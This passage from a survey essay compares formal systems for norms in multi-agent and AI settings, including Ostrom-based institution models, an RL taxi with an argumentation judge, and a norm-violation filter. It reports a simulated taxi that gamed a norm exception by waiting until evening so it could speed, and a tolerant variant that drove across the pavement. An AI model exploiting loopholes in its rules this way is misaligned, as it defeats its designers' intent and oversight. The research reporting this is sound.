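1. The boundary rules make Anna and Ben participants, and the position rules make them drivers.
2. The starting facts are that the light is red and an ambulance is waiting.
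3. The choice rules let each driver stay or cross. Anna's two options become two branches, and each of these splits into two for Ben. Because they act simultaneously, the program marks that Ben doesn't know which branch he is on.
4. The control rules fill in the four endings. The ambulance gets through in only one of them.

Adding the ban leaves only the ending where both drivers stay. A further rule, with priority 2, could let drivers cross for ambulances. This would restore all four endings, but selfish drivers would still stay. If another rule removed the option of staying when an ambulance is waiting, both would cross, for a total of 6.

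Input/output logic gave no reason to prefer either ranking of the two norms. Here a community can try both rankings and compare the results by total welfare or another measure.

The program's main example involves two fishers, Alice and Bob, and two fishing spots. Ostrom and two colleagues had analysed the same problem by hand in 1994. Under the default rules, the model predicts that the fishers will fight over a spot about half the time. A rule that gives a spot to whoever arrives first stops the fights, but the fishers still race for the better spot. If a randomly chosen fisher can instead claim a spot by announcing it in advance, the racing stops too.

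At the junction, however, the ban on crossing removes that action from the game, so the ban is a constraint rather than a norm. A modeller could keep the action and add a control rule under which a driver who crosses may be fined. Anna could then cross, but the fine would be no different from any other loss in the game unless the modeller also recorded that she had broken a rule.

The predictions also depend on how the participants make decisions, which Montes and colleagues leave the user to specify. This choice matters in practice. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* describes laboratory experiments in which people took less from a shared resource when they could talk to each other, although game theory predicted that talk would make no difference. The language also has no rules yet about who knows what, so the user cannot add a rule under which Ben misses the siren.

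### Groups that vote on their own rules

Ostrom also identified eight features of communities whose shared resources lasted. These communities have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for members in changing the rules, monitoring, graduated sanctions and accessible ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities don't challenge their right to organise themselves, and large systems contain smaller ones.

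In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, expressed the first six of these in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true at a given time from the events so far. Their version distinguishes what an agent can physically do from what it is permitted to do, so an agent can break a rule. A typical case runs as follows:

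1. An agent takes more than its ration from the common pool.
2. A monitor reports it, which adds one to its count of offences.
3. The head of the institution temporarily removes its power to request resources. After a second offence, the head may exclude it.
4. The agent can appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the head lifts the sanction and subtracts the offence from the count.

Anna can defend her crossing in an appeal, but the formal rules don't include grounds for appeal. The head just accepts or rejects it. A successful appeal would remove her offence from the count, whereas the compliance pipeline of Slavkovik and colleagues records the breach and waives the fine.

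*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) provides one such ground in a programming language that keeps sanctions separate from norms. In its example, Alice has three seconds to do something and faces a fine if she fails, unless she is in an emergency. Another norm gives Bob two seconds to collect the fine, and the system removes him if he doesn't. A similar rule could spare Anna, but the program only checks whether "emergency" is on its list of facts, so somebody else has to decide what belongs on that list.

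Pitt and colleagues tested their principles on 120 simulated agents, 100 of them members of an institution. The agents drew on a pool of up to 10,000 units, which refilled at varying rates. In some runs, half the members could take up to 20% more than their share. Monitoring also used up resources. Institutions that followed the principles lasted longer and kept more of their members.

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for institutions like these to endure. A simulation can't establish that in general, particularly one that leaves out two of the eight principles and assumes the monitor never makes a mistake. The members also had narrow control over their rules. They voted on whether to share the resource by queue or by ration, so they could not have invented an exception for emergencies.

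*Self-governing systems* (2025), by researchers at Imperial College London and Stanford, extends this work to groups of people and AI systems. It argues that members must sometimes be able to break a rule to show that it needs changing. For example, if many drivers broke a traffic rule to let ambulances pass and caused no accidents, Britain would have a reason to rewrite its Highway Code. But the paper warns that unlimited power to change rules tends to produce paradoxes and inconsistencies, and it recommends limiting that power.

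Groups can also spend too long deciding. *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (Scott, Mertzani and colleagues, 2024) simulates agents who share a bicycle with many seats. They have to agree where to ride and how hard to pedal while they compete with other bikes and flee a threat. Debating every move would take too long, so the riders can agree in advance on rules that eliminate options, such as destinations beyond a certain distance. If only one destination remains, they don't need a vote. Similarly, Anna and Ben could follow an agreed rule about ambulances but have no time to negotiate one.

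*AgentCity* (2026) describes a pre-registered experiment in which agents with a shared pool of resources write their own rules. The researchers add Ostrom's principles cumulatively to measure how much each contributes. The weakness of this design is that a principle's effect may depend on which others are already active. For example, sanctions might achieve little without monitoring.

### A learner with a judge

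In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Alcaraz compares such an agent to Pinocchio, who chases rewards and needs Jiminy Cricket to tell him right from wrong. In his pipeline, Jiminy's part goes to a judge that uses the stakeholders' avatars described earlier:

1. The agent acts, and the program describes the result as a list of facts, such as "in a city" or "parking nearby".
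2. The avatars use these facts to argue about whether each norm applies. An argument is accepted if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat everything that does.
3. If a norm still applies and the agent has broken it, the judge sends a violation signal.
4. For each action, the agent learns to estimate two numbers, the future reward and the number of future violations.

To choose an action, the agent first keeps those with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest reward. In one example, a taxi is approaching a customer in a 50 km/h zone with a parking spot nearby:

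| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop on the road** | 100 | 1 |
| **Drive at 30 km/h** | 40 | 0 |
| **Drive at 50 km/h** | 60 | 0 |
| **Drive at 70 km/h** | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. Alcaraz uses separate numbers for reward and norms so that a large reward cannot outweigh a norm, as it could in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Markov game.

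Alcaraz tested the pipeline on a simulated taxi in a small grid, with three norms and two million training steps. In the first version, the taxi scored 77, compared with a best possible score of 79 without violations. In the second, it achieved the best possible score of 140.5 without breaking a norm, but it did so by exploiting an exception. Taxis could speed if they were running late, and a taxi counted as late whenever it carried a passenger in the evening. The taxi therefore waited until evening to pick up its passenger. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and tests ways to limit it in separate simulations. A driverless car allowed to cross red lights to let ambulances pass might similarly learn to drive in front of them.

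At the junction, if an avatar argues successfully for an ambulance exception, crossing isn't a violation and needs no justification. If none does, the car stays, however much the patient would gain from crossing, because avoiding violations takes priority.

If there are two norms without exceptions, "do not cross on red" and "move forward for ambulances", either choice violates one of them, so the reward decides what the car does. If the designer has set the reward to total welfare, the car crosses when it estimates the chance that Ben will move at above 0.2, the same threshold as for an unselfish Anna. The judge still records a violation, so this is close to a justified violation. But the designer had to supply both the second norm and the right reward.

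Learned estimates also rarely tie exactly, so a tiny difference in expected violations could determine which action the agent chooses. Alcaraz therefore tested a variant that ignores small differences. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi drove across the pavement to save time, which the strict version did not do. A large tolerance therefore permits violations for convenience as well as justified ones.

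### Norms that can be half satisfied

The judge treats a norm as either broken or not. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, give each norm a score instead. It is zero or more if the agent satisfies the norm, and negative if the agent violates it, with larger violations scoring lower. A filter then adjusts the agent's planned action to minimise

(change from the plan)² + η × (weighted sum of violations)

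The number η sets how strongly the filter corrects the agent.

Suppose one filter controls both cars at the junction, with η = 1. Both cars plan to stay where they are, and the ambulance can pass only if each moves forward two metres. Each metre that a car goes over the line counts as a violation of 1. Each metre by which the cars fall short of two counts as 6, because making way has a higher weight.

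| Both cars move | Change from plan | Crossing the line | Blocking the ambulance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 metres** | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| **1 metre** | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **2 metres** | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The filter moves both cars one metre, which breaks the stop-line rule and still leaves the ambulance stuck. Raising the weight on blocking the ambulance from 6 to 10 would move them the full two metres, but the designer would have to notice the problem first. Scoring the ambulance's passage as all or nothing would describe its needs better, but the proof that a best correction always exists assumes that scores change continuously.

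Batzorig and colleagues also add up an agent's violations over time into a total they call "mechanical guilt", so that human overseers can monitor it. A car that goes two metres over the line adds 4 to this total, whether it crosses for an ambulance or to save time. With the higher weight, not crossing would add 20 in the ambulance case and nothing in the other. An overseer could therefore distinguish the two violations by comparing what each added with what not crossing would have added, provided the weights are right.

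The method's main success concerns groups. Four simulated agents each headed for their own goal across a shared space, sometimes passing too close to one another. Batzorig and colleagues added norms in stages:

| Norms in the filter | Time steps with near-collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| **Each agent's own** | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| **Also between pairs** | 3.1% | 92.2% |
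| **Also for the whole group** | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Norms for individual agents barely helped, much as individual duties could not replace the pair's duty in the deontic games. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for dividing responsibility for the group's norms among its members. They also have not yet compared their filter with alternative methods.

### One framework or several?

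Here is how the four main systems do on the five tests:

| System | Others' views | The group | Common welfare | Adopting norms | Justified violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montes and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes, by a chosen measure | By the community only | No |
| Pitt and colleagues | No | Yes | Mainly as the institution's survival | By voting | Appeals, but no grounds |
| Alcaraz | Only stakeholders' arguments | No | Only if the reward includes it | No | Only when norms conflict |
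| Batzorig and colleagues | No | Yes | Only as a weighted norm | No | Only by comparing alternatives |

Researchers disagree about whether to fill these gaps with one general framework or by linking specialised ones.

Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021) favour a common framework in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*. They surveyed languages for designing multi-agent systems and found no agreement on a shared set of concepts. Most of the languages could not represent norms or agents that adapt to them, so the authors propose a new general model that includes both. Batzorig and colleagues similarly argue for a common vocabulary, because researchers in AI safety, control theory and human-machine interaction use different terms for closely related things.

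The survey of programming languages by Yan and colleagues shows why shared definitions matter. In some of these languages, a sanction is an obligation on somebody to act, while in another it is a change to the environment. One program could therefore sanction Anna by ordering an official to fine her, and another by taking the money directly. Linking the programs would require translating between these definitions, and a mistake in the translation could make her pay twice or not at all.

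Testing systems on the same scenarios would also make their results comparable. The four systems in the table were tested on different scenarios, involving fishers, a pool of resources, a taxi and moving agents, so their scores don't show which handles norms best.

Another argument for integration is that modules that each work as intended can still cause problems together. In the taxi simulation, the judge correctly found no violation at any step, and the learner correctly maximised its reward. Neither was designed to detect that the taxi was waiting for an exception to apply.

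Alcaraz nonetheless defends linking separate methods, arguing that normative reasoning, argumentation and system architectures serve different purposes. His pipeline uses argumentation to handle disputes about exceptions and reinforcement learning to handle uncertain consequences. A designer can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

Speed is another reason to keep methods separate. Scott and colleagues report that simple implementations of the Event Calculus were too slow for simulations with many agents or long sequences of events. Pitt and colleagues specified their institution in the Event Calculus but ran the experiments in C++. The game trees of Montes and colleagues also grow quickly. If 20 drivers each choose once between staying and crossing, the tree has over a million endings.

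A general language may also be able to describe any behaviour without predicting it. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) combines compliance with Ostrom's eight principles and the risk of sanctions into one utility:

(weighted compliance with each principle) − (severity × probability of each sanction)

The formula has eight weights for compliance, eight for severity and two numbers that shape a curve. A modeller who can set all 18 freely could explain either choice, whether Anna crosses or stays. Critics make the same objection to payoff terms for norms. As written, the probability of a sanction depends on the principle but not on the action, so it can't affect her choice. Several of the principles, such as monitoring and cheap dispute resolution, describe a well-designed institution rather than rules a driver could obey or break.

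Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, argues that advice on reform needs a common framework and a family of theories, because otherwise it may rest on naive ideas about which institutions are good. But she leaves specific predictions to specialised models of highly simplified situations. She also warns against using a model where its assumptions don't fit, such as one that assumes selfish drivers in a city where most people make way.
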